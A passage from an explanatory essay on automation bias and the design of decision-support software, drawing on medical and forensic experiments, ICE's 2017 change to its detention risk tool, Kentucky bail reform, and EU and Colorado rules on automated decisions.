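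Fillers also change how often examiners see a true match. People tend to overlook whatever is rare in a series of cases, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (2022) examines the proportion of matching prints as a possible source of error. If nearly every print an examiner checks is a true match, planted non-matches could help by making non-matches less rare. In a list of 15 where at most one print can match, adding more non-matches would make the match even rarer, and examiners might miss it more often.

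Fillers also take time, and adding three to a list of 15 means 20% more comparisons. In a ranked list, they have to be similar enough to take high places. A filler in last place would test whether the examiner reads to the end, but it would do little to protect the innocent person at the top.

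## Showing the recommendation before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Shuffled lists and fillers change what the software shows, but a designer can instead change only when its recommendation appears. Suppose a caseworker has to decide whether a claim for housing support is genuine. The screen can show her the recommendation along with the claim, show it after she has recorded her own decision and then let her change her decision, or show it only if she clicks a button.

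A recommendation shown with the case can strongly influence the reviewer's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Some of the gap is probably because correct suggestions helped.

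### Why committing first might help

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation might be less anchored by it, because they start from the evidence and get the recommendation as a second opinion. They also have to open the file, which reviewers who see the recommendation first can skip by accepting it.

A reviewer's first decision, made before she sees the recommendation, also preserves information the software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges use facts missing from the software's records, such as a defendant's remorse, but are also affected by irrelevant factors such as fatigue. The first decision reflects both, so it is independent of the software but not necessarily better.

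Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation may not improve their decisions. A caseworker who knows the recommendation is coming can enter any answer just to reach it. Or she may stick to her answer because she has already recorded it, and reject good advice along with bad.

For yes-or-no decisions, a little arithmetic shows when this matters. Let h be the reviewer's accuracy alone, R the share of cases in which only the software is right, and W the share in which only the reviewer is right. If she switches to the software's answer in a fraction r of the R cases and a fraction w of the W cases, then

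final accuracy = h + r × R − w × W

Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 of 100 cases and the software in 85, with 12 cases that only the software gets right and 7 that only she does. If she switches to the software's answer in half of all disagreements, she ends with 82.5 right answers. If recording her own judgement first makes her switch in only a quarter, she ends with 81.25. Now suppose the software deteriorates until it is right in 60 cases, with 8 that only it gets right and 28 that only she does. Switching half the time leaves her with 70 right answers, and switching a quarter of the time leaves her with 75. Switching less often, without judging better when the software is right, therefore loses her 1.25 right answers when the software is better than she is and gains her 5 when it is much worse. To improve decisions made with good software, recording her judgement first has to prevent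 more harmful switches than helpful ones.

### The early experiments, 2019 to 2022

Green and Chen's (2019) participants scored highest when they made a prediction, saw the assessment and then predicted again, which suggested that asking for the reviewer's own judgement first could help. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured how far advice moves people who have already answered. They asked 103 American online workers to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. Each worker then saw a program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and answered again.

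The workers changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), 340 of them towards the program's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 72 correct predictions.

The 7.6% figure makes the workers look more resistant to advice than they were, because 72% of their first answers already matched the program's. The advice removed 290 of the 1,458 disagreements, or 20%, close to the share in Kentucky and Dane County. As a share of disagreements, advice predicting a new offence had the stronger effect. It removed 26% of 309 disagreements, while advice predicting no new offence removed 18% of 1,149. The researchers report that advice predicting no new offence had the stronger effect. It did produce more changes, but workers had also disagreed with it more often.

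In a follow-up, paying people for accurate predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. Each version had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone in these experiments made their own judgement before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether people would have changed their judgements more if they had seen the advice alongside the case.

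In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared different times for showing people an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing functions", features meant to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. These workers either answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

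When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its suggestion immediately chose the suggested ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, workers chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. Workers with no AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

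The forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. Workers found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the immediate suggestion. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, so the designs lowered r as well as w. Unaided workers were right only 42% of the time, far less often than the AI, so rejecting its recommendations tended to reduce accuracy.

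The three forcing designs had workers commit to an answer first, ask for the recommendation, or wait for it. Their results did not differ significantly, and the main comparison pools them. The 16-point drop in following bad advice therefore does not show that committing first works better than asking or waiting. Workers also found the forcing designs more complex. The gains were larger among people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

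Showing advice only on request has another weakness, which this experiment could not isolate. People ask when they feel unsure, and they don't feel unsure about all their mistakes. If a caseworker makes 20 errors in 100 cases and doubts 8 of those decisions, she won't ask for help with the other 12. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts someone's first idea, which is a reason to wait until the reviewer asks.

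### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made the comparison with professionals instead of online workers. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The software showed its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the software's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers.

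| | Software's answer shown with the X-ray | Shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the software's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearer findings, software right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearer findings, software wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

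The overall rates are not very informative because few findings were present. A radiologist who answered "no" to everything would have matched the software 89% of the time and been right 93% of the time. On the flagged findings, which are more informative, the radiologists who gave their own answer first followed the software less. They were more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. These differences are small for groups of eleven and eight people, and the difference in time could easily be chance.

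The jump at the 60% cut-off shows the flag's influence more clearly. Radiologists who saw the software's answer with the X-ray were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cut-off than just below it. The jump was 11 points for those who committed to an answer first. The flag can't have caused most of those 11 points, because these radiologists had nearly always settled their answers before they saw it. The flag's influence on the other group was therefore probably nearer 13 points than 24.

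The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the software's. They changed their answer in about 5% of disagreements, compared with 20% for the online workers who judged defendants. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort and that people regret a reversed decision more, even when reversing it was right. The form may also have contributed, because every answer started at "no" and a radiologist who had overlooked a finding could leave it there.

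Committing to a judgement first protected these radiologists from anchoring, but the software then contributed almost nothing. The software was more accurate than the radiologists (94% against 90%), though the researchers defined the correct answer by the majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed. The radiologists who committed first also rated the software less useful and were less inclined to consult a colleague when they disagreed with it.

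### A heart-sound classifier that fails

Committing to a judgement first should help most when the software malfunctions, because the reviewer can compare the bad advice with her own answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). The 48 participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that they believed was 96% accurate.

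The researchers set the AI's recommendations by hand so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and answered again.

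Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation gave first answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds were not getting harder. The researchers had predicted that committing first would help, but in the last block the participants who did so scored 52.1%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 64.6%.

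That gap is a little more than one sound in ten. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval of −2 to 27 points, so the gap alone could be due to chance. The paper's significant result (p = 0.037) is that the difference between the groups changed over the four blocks. The groups did not differ significantly over all 40 sounds. The trial is therefore good evidence that committing to a judgement first gave no dependable protection here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

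Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, the AI contradicted participants exactly when they were right. Suppose a physician knows that she classifies 75% of sounds correctly and believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

The reviewer should defer to the AI, even if she has already written down her own answer, unless she stops believing the reported 96% accuracy. Participants' trust in the AI did fall, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but so did their confidence in themselves. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation lost confidence in their first answers, even though those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before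 they doubted the AI.

Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Counting how often the AI contradicted the reviewer could have revealed the fault. An AI that was 96% accurate would contradict our physician on about 27% of sounds, while one that was always wrong would contradict her on 75%. If the AI were 96% accurate, as she believed, she would see seven or more contradictions in ten sounds less than 1% of the time. The hospital could run this check automatically, but only if she records an answer before she sees the recommendation.

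Real faults may be subtler than a drop to zero. The mismatched pictures appeared in the same block as the worst advice, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. The participants also heard sounds without meeting patients.

### Counting the right answers that software overturns

The heart-sound trial recorded unaided answers only from the participants who committed to an answer first, whereas an experiment in pathology recorded them from everyone. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis. The researchers asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images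 again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen.

The percentage matters because one kind of genetic test may miss a mutation if fewer than 25% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

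An experiment that gave the AI to only one of two groups could not produce this count. It would show the difference between the groups' averages, which combines answers the AI corrected with answers it made wrong. With no time limit, the AI reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, but it still moved more answers to the wrong side of the cut-off than to the correct side.

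The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off for 4 of the 20 images, and the experts working alone got 80% of these right, the AI could have misled them on about 90 answers and would have done so on 42% of those.

Some of the 38 changes would have happened without the AI, however, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers, such as 24% and then 27%. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so nobody knows how many.

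### Time pressure

The pathology experts estimated half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. They changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing the AI's recommendation 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

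Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling each aided estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the weight on the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance also rose significantly.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Even if an expert ignored the AI, their second estimate would resemble a good AI's because both track the truth. The less precise the expert's first estimate, the more this resemblance inflates the AI's weight in the model. Experts working alone were less accurate when they had to hurry, so some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 may come from less precise first estimates rather than stronger anchoring.

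The earlier experiments on time pressure that Rosbach and colleagues review also conflict. In some, people relied more on automation when they had to hurry, and in others they relied on it less. A ten-second limit also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which is having too many cases in a day.

None of these experiments set a time limit for people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues found that committing first took no extra time, but their radiologists could take as long as they liked. Reviewers in a hurry might give a hasty first answer and then defer to the software's.

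### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a formal procedure for committing to a judgement before seeing information that could bias it. One reason was a 2006 experiment in which Dror and Charlton gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged, along with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Under Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, a procedure Dror and Kukucka set out in 2021, examiners should avoid irrelevant information altogether. They should limit and delay relevant information that could bias them, and document its effect.

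*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* applies the procedure to police searches for a face. The most cautious version removes the software's scores and shuffles the candidates. In a less drastic version, the examiner compares the faces and records a decision before the system shows the scores. The examiner may change the decision after seeing them if the system records the change. A colleague who doesn't know the first examiner's answer then repeats the comparison.

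Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the score prevents the score from affecting the first recorded decision in that case. The benefit is greatest when a court hears both the score and the examiner's opinion. Suppose the score makes the odds of a match 10 times higher, and an independent comparison by an examiner makes them another 20 times higher. Together they make the odds 200 times higher. If the examiner agreed only because of the score, the opinion adds nothing and the right figure is 10, but a jury that didn't know this would count the same evidence twice.

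Hiding the score doesn't entirely remove the software's influence, because the software has already chosen which faces are on the list, and the examiner knows it. Experience with earlier cases can also affect later ones, as it did when participants in the heart-sound study lost confidence in their first answers.

Once the score appears, the procedure only documents what happens. A log may record that an examiner changed "no match" to "match" after seeing a score of 98, but a reader can't tell from it whether the score led the examiner to notice a missed feature or to abandon a sound judgement. In their facial recognition paper, Stewart and Kukucka accept that revealing scores later would not necessarily prevent bias, but they recommend it because it makes the influence visible.

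A laboratory can use the log to send every changed decision to a second examiner who hasn't seen the score. In the pathology experiment, the AI led experts to change their decision in 67 of 560 estimates, so this rule would have required a second reading for about 12% of them. Those readings would have covered all the answers that changed, 38 from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

The log is useful only if the first judgement is serious. An examiner who expects a score within seconds could record "inconclusive" every time and wait. To discourage this, the laboratory could hide the scores in a random tenth of cases and let the first decision stand. Examiners wouldn't know in advance which cases these were, so they would have reason to do every first comparison properly. The drawback is that decisions in those cases lose any benefit the score could have provided.

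## Who decides what reviewers see

Someone other than the reviewer decides what appears on the screen, when it appears and how much effort it takes to disagree. An examiner who sees a score only after recording an answer, for example, did not choose that order. The auditors of VioGén, the Spanish police tool, took its 95% agreement rate to mean that an algorithm was making the decision. A stronger claim is that the designers are making it, since they choose the cut-offs, the wording and the list of possible answers. American immigration detention is a good test of this claim, because in 2017 an agency removed one answer from its software but still let its officers give that answer themselves.

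### The tool that stopped recommending release

After Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, it must decide whether to detain them while the deportation case continues. The law requires detention for some people, such as those with certain convictions. For everyone else, the decision is supposed to depend on individual risk. Since 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which Koulish and Evans (2020) describe in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. The program combines database records with interview answers, rates both danger to the public and flight risk as low, medium or high, and uses the two ratings to make a recommendation. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

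The program originally had four possible outputs: detain without bond, detain with a stated bond, leave the choice to a supervisor, or release. ICE removed the bond output in February 2015 and the release output on 5 June 2017. The June version also referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. From then on, the program recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimates that releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

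The estimate comes from a regression discontinuity design like the one in the bail studies, but with the date in place of a score. People ICE processed a few days before 5 June should be much like those it processed a few days after, so a sudden drop in releases on that date probably comes from the new version. Gradual changes, such as a slow shift in whom ICE arrests, would not produce a sudden drop. The estimate would be misleading if something else that affected releases started the same day, such as an instruction to officers that came with the software.

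ICE changed the program's flight-risk scoring and its recommendations at the same time, so Hausman cannot separate the two effects. Suppose an officer used to see "medium flight risk, supervisor to decide" for a certain kind of case and now sees "high flight risk, detain". If she detains more of these people, she may think they are likely to disappear because of the new rating, or she may have taken the new recommendation as a sign of what the agency wants. Separating the two effects would take a group whose scores stayed the same while their recommendations changed, which Albright had in Kentucky. The distinction matters less for the question of who decides, because ICE chose both the scoring and the recommendations.

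### Why so few officers overrode

Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often, although these now covered people for whom the earlier version would have recommended release or referral. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

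The drop in referrals may have reduced releases more than the removal of the release recommendation did. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, suppose the old version recommends detention for 700, refers 240 to supervisors and recommends release for 60. If supervisors release 30% of the people referred to them, officers accept 40% of release recommendations, and 1% of detention recommendations are overridden, then 72 + 24 + 7 = 103 people are released. The new version refers 80 people and recommends detention for the other 920. If supervisors still release 30% of referrals and 2.5% of detention recommendations are now overridden, 24 + 23 = 47 people are released. In this example, the drop in referrals leads to 48 fewer releases and the removal of the release recommendation to 24 fewer, while the extra overrides add 16.

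Hausman knows of no setting in which judges have so rarely overridden recommendations to detain. ICE officers answer to supervisors in the agency that designs the tool, while judges can ignore a recommendation without displeasing an employer. The same tool might therefore have changed fewer decisions in a court.

Managers could steer officers long before risk software existed. Hausman cites Mummolo's finding that after the New York City police department required more paperwork for each street stop, officers made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of searches. ICE could have tried to get the same result as its software change with a written order to stop releasing people, but such an order would have been easy to challenge. Koulish and Evans argue that the regulations require a case-by-case assessment and forbid blanket detention for people whom the law allows ICE to release.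 The software change formally kept the individual assessment, since an officer still reviewed every case.

### Officers who had already departed from the tool

The move towards detention began before the new version. A presidential order in January 2017 and two memoranda in February told immigration officers to treat all violations alike, whatever the person's record. Koulish and Evans examined 33,413 cases from ICE's New York City office between 2013 and mid-2019. For people the program rated a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, when the program stopped recommending release.

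The officers and supervisors in New York were therefore already detaining people whom the program would have released. Hausman's estimate is compatible with this, because it measures the sudden fall in June and leaves out any gradual decline before it. The program had stopped making the recommendation that reviewers disagreed with, so their agreement rate would have risen even if they had kept detaining the same people. The later drop in overrides does not mean that they had changed their minds.

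Koulish and Evans conclude that officers "trained" the algorithm, since their dissent led ICE to change it. For 2017, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The February memoranda could have caused both the overrides and the new version, and monthly figures from one office aren't enough to tell whether they did or whether the overrides prompted the new version.

The evidence that officers influenced the program is stronger for earlier years. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), which uses internal documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit, reports that ICE changed the points for certain offences and the cut-offs between risk bands so that supervisors would override the program less often. Some characteristics that had counted as low risk became moderate risk. ICE also judged the program by how often staff overrode it, so the people maintaining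 it had a reason to make it agree with the staff.

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the program. Reviewers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, so the simplest way to reduce objections was to make the program stricter. But objections also varied when the program didn't change. Officers' disagreement under one version fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. An agency that changes its software whenever overrides rise may therefore be responding to the political calendar.

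Adapting software to its users' decisions can still change those decisions. Suppose the program recommends release for 100 people, and officers override it for 40 of them. ICE responds by lowering the cut-off for detention, so that the program recommends detaining 50 of the 100, including those 40. If officers then accept every recommendation, overrides fall from 40 to none, but detentions rise from 40 to 50.

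### Recommendations and decisions in New York, 2014 to 2018

The New York figures show how recommendations and decisions moved together. They cover people whom the law allowed ICE to release.

| | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program's output** | | | |
| Detain without bond | 53% | 72% | 87% |
| Detain with bond | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave to supervisor | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| Release | 7% | 5% | 0% |
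| **Final decision** | | | |
| Detained without bond | 60% | 94% | 98% |
| Detained with bond | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Released | 26% | 5% | 2% |

Releases fell much further between 2014 and 2016 than between 2016 and 2018. The first fall followed the February 2015 version, which removed the bond output and, Koulish and Evans report, made recent entry the main sign of flight risk. The government had also told ICE to concentrate on people with serious convictions and on recent arrivals, so the people counted in 2016 probably differed from those counted in 2014. The table can't show how much of the fall came from the software.

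Figures from New York in 2014 suggest that officers did not always want more detention than the program recommended. The program recommended release for 292 people there that year, and ICE released 1,025. For at least 733 of them, the program had recommended something else or left the choice to a supervisor. There was little sign of such leniency later. ICE detained without bond 35% of the people with low ratings on both risks in 2014, 61% in 2016 and 96% (158 of 164) in 2018.

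The New York figures end in mid-July 2019 and Hausman's study concerns the 2017 change, so neither shows how ICE uses the program today.

### Where Kentucky put its cut-off

Kentucky's legislature also steered decisions through recommendations, but towards release and in a public law. In 2011 it told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to defendants with fewer than 4 points, whereas the legislature set the line at 14.

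The legislature could not have determined the right cut-off from the risk scores alone, because the scores only rank defendants and any cut-off is consistent with that ranking. With a cut-off of 2, the recommendations would have been stricter than judges' past decisions, and with a cut-off of 14 they were much more lenient. Albright therefore calls the choice normative. The state's incarcerated population had grown over the previous decade, and the state wanted to reduce it.

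Even a cut-off of 4 would have called for judges to change some of their decisions. Before the law, they gave lenient bail to 60% of defendants with no points and to 18% of those with 13. Recommendations that matched the overall rate of lenient bail would still have favored it for the other 40% of the first group and stricter bail for some of the second. Existing practice combined many judges' views, so no single cut-off could have reproduced it.

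### Preferences presented as predictions

In *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) use their title as the name for this kind of design, in which algorithms are used to nudge decision-makers towards particular social outcomes. They analyse it with economists' models of strategic communication, in which a sender slants a message to get the response they want. They warn that altering predictions to express a policy preference makes the predictions less informative, and that decision-makers may then ignore them.

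In a hypothetical court, half of the defendants have a 10% chance of missing court and half have a 30% chance. The judge orders supervision for anyone above 15%, so with accurate scores she supervises the riskier half. The designer thinks that is too many and displays 10% for everybody. At first the judge supervises nobody. She then notices that about 20% of the people labelled "10%" miss court, and since she can no longer see which ones are risky, she treats everyone as a 20% risk and supervises them all. The false scores have increased supervision, which the designer wanted to reduce, and removed the information the judge needed to leave the safer half unsupervised.

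Cowgill and Stevenson recommend keeping predictions and preferences separate. Kentucky came close to this in 2011, when its scoring rules stayed the same and the legislature stated its preference as a recommendation in the statute, where anyone could read it. ICE changed the points, bands and recommendations together, so an officer who saw "high risk" could not tell how much of the rating reflected the person and how much reflected the agency's priorities.

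The theory fits the ICE officers less well in one respect, because they kept following a recommendation that was the same in nine cases out of ten and so carried little information. They may have treated it as an instruction, which they could obey without believing anything about the person. Many may also have wanted to detain people anyway, as the New York overrides suggest.

The program began as an attempt to make detention less harsh. Koulish and Calvo trace it to choice architecture, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in their book *Nudge*. Whoever arranges a set of options influences what people choose, as a cafeteria manager does by putting fruit or cake at eye level. According to Koulish and Calvo, Sunstein, then an adviser to President Obama, argued for the program as a nudge, and the administration hoped the program would restrain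 officers whom it expected to be punitive.

Officers could see the nudge and treated it as the administration's policy, and the override box let them register their opposition. Later versions used the same screens to steer officers the other way, and few objected. Whether a nudge favors leniency therefore depends on who controls it. An officer's right to override also does little to protect the person under arrest if the officer agrees with the new direction.

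### The reviewer's authority

A designer can object that the reviewer still decides. ICE officers could order a release after June 2017, and Kentucky's judges rejected more than half of the legislature's recommendations. The objection is partly right. About 90% of the people in ICE's decisions would have stayed in detention under either version of the program, and the redesign changed the result for about 5 in every 100, so it would be an exaggeration to say that its designers decided the other 95 cases.

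For those 5, the objection is much weaker. Suppose a woman has low ratings on both risks. The old version would have recommended release and her officer would have accepted that, but under the new version he accepts detention. She would have gone home if ICE had not changed the software or if the officer had overridden its recommendation, so both the designer and the officer are responsible for her detention.

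The reviewer and the designer also know different things. The officer sees one file at a time and cannot tell which of his decisions would have gone the other way under the old version. Someone with access to all the records can see that releases have halved. Reviewers can't be expected to correct a shift that no single file reveals, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for examining each case and the designer responsible for the pattern across cases.

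Judges and designers can each blame the other. If recommendations shield judges from blame, as Albright's model assumes, some of that blame must shift to the designer. But the designer can reply that the judge had full discretion, which leaves the defendant with nobody to hold to account.

### Neutral displays and unintended effects

Every display influences reviewers somehow, so a designer can't be at fault merely for influencing them. A hospital can print a risk as "20%" or "20 out of 100", and clinicians in Slovic and colleagues' study kept more patients in hospital after reading the second. Leaving the number out would also affect decisions.

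No display is neutral, but displays differ in how much they influence reviewers and in which direction, and a designer can compare them. The 2017 change removed one of the answers, which goes further than rewording a risk. The lack of a neutral display also gives designers a reason to explain their choices. A hospital that prints a risk as "20%" needs a reason for doing so if another accurate version would lead to a different number of discharges.

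Many designers don't intend to influence reviewers. A programmer may set every answer on an X-ray form to "no" because a form needs a starting value, and the website in the Los Angeles trial recorded unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out. A county may copy its cut-offs from a neighbour. The effect on the person concerned is the same whether or not anyone planned it, so intention is a poor test of whether designers influence decisions. Intention matters more for blame, since a designer who never thought about a default is less to blame than one who chose it to raise refusals, but that excuse weakens once the agency's own records show what the default does.

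Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties share the design, because each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. A vendor may build the ranking, an agency may set the cut-off, a manager may decide how many files each reviewer must close in a day, and a legislature may require a written reason for overrides.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells that figure to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending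 decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that the rule did not apply to it because a bank employee decided about the loan. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applicants with a poor score.

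The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either organisation. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether national law validly permitted such scoring.

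The phrase "draws strongly" sets no percentage. The finding about refusals is only an agreement rate, and a bank might have refused the same people after seeing unpaid debts in its own files. But the Court was deciding who owes the applicant an explanation, and for that purpose it is reasonable to look at how closely decisions follow the score, because applicants could hardly prove what a bank would have done without it.

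The ruling would be less likely to cover systems whose reviewers often disagree with the software. Kentucky's judges overrode most of the legislature's recommendations, so it would be hard to say the judges drew strongly on them, yet the recommendations had a large effect on bail. A test based on how closely decisions follow the software can miss a large influence if most reviewers started out opposed to its advice.

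### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the design more directly. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly where a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

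Awareness is a modest aim, since written warnings alone did not change the bail decisions of Engel and Grgić-Hlača's jurors. A provider might try to comply with the article by putting a notice on the screen, which would probably achieve little if the reviewer has no means of checking the recommendation. But the article also requires measures in proportion to the risk, and the provider must build them into the system where technically feasible or identify them for the organisation that uses it. Linking to the original evidence, or recording the reviewer's first answer before the recommendation appears, would meet that requirement better than a notice.

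When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers may exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. The second check is less useful if both people see the same match score, and the article does not require anyone to hide it.

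The Act also exempts a system in a listed field, such as recruitment, from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system that improves the result of a completed human activity can qualify. A provider whose system shows its output only after the reviewer has finished might therefore have lighter duties than one whose system shows it beside the case. Systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption.

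The original text applied these duties to the listed fields from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, covers automated decision-making technology that organisations use to "make, guide, or assist" decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies only if the technology materially influences the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law exempts software that only organises or presents information for human review, provided that it produces no score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the decision.

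In August, Colorado proposed rules to accompany the law that set out when to presume that a software output had influenced a decision. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the output had to concern the person, the decision-maker had to have reviewed it or received information that it had screened, and the final outcome had to be consistent with it. The presumption also covered software that limits the available options or sets a threshold. A recruiter who never sees an applicant because the software filtered the list would therefore not escape the rule by pointing out that she had followed no recommendation.

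The third condition relied on agreement, so it would have caught a recruiter who already preferred the top-ranked applicant and missed one whom the ranking led to reject a good applicant for a reason the software did not give. The state adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. Under the adopted text, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a score or recommendation about a person is presumed to influence the decision if the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". According to Staney, a decision that departs from the output is now one kind of evidence against influence.

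In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

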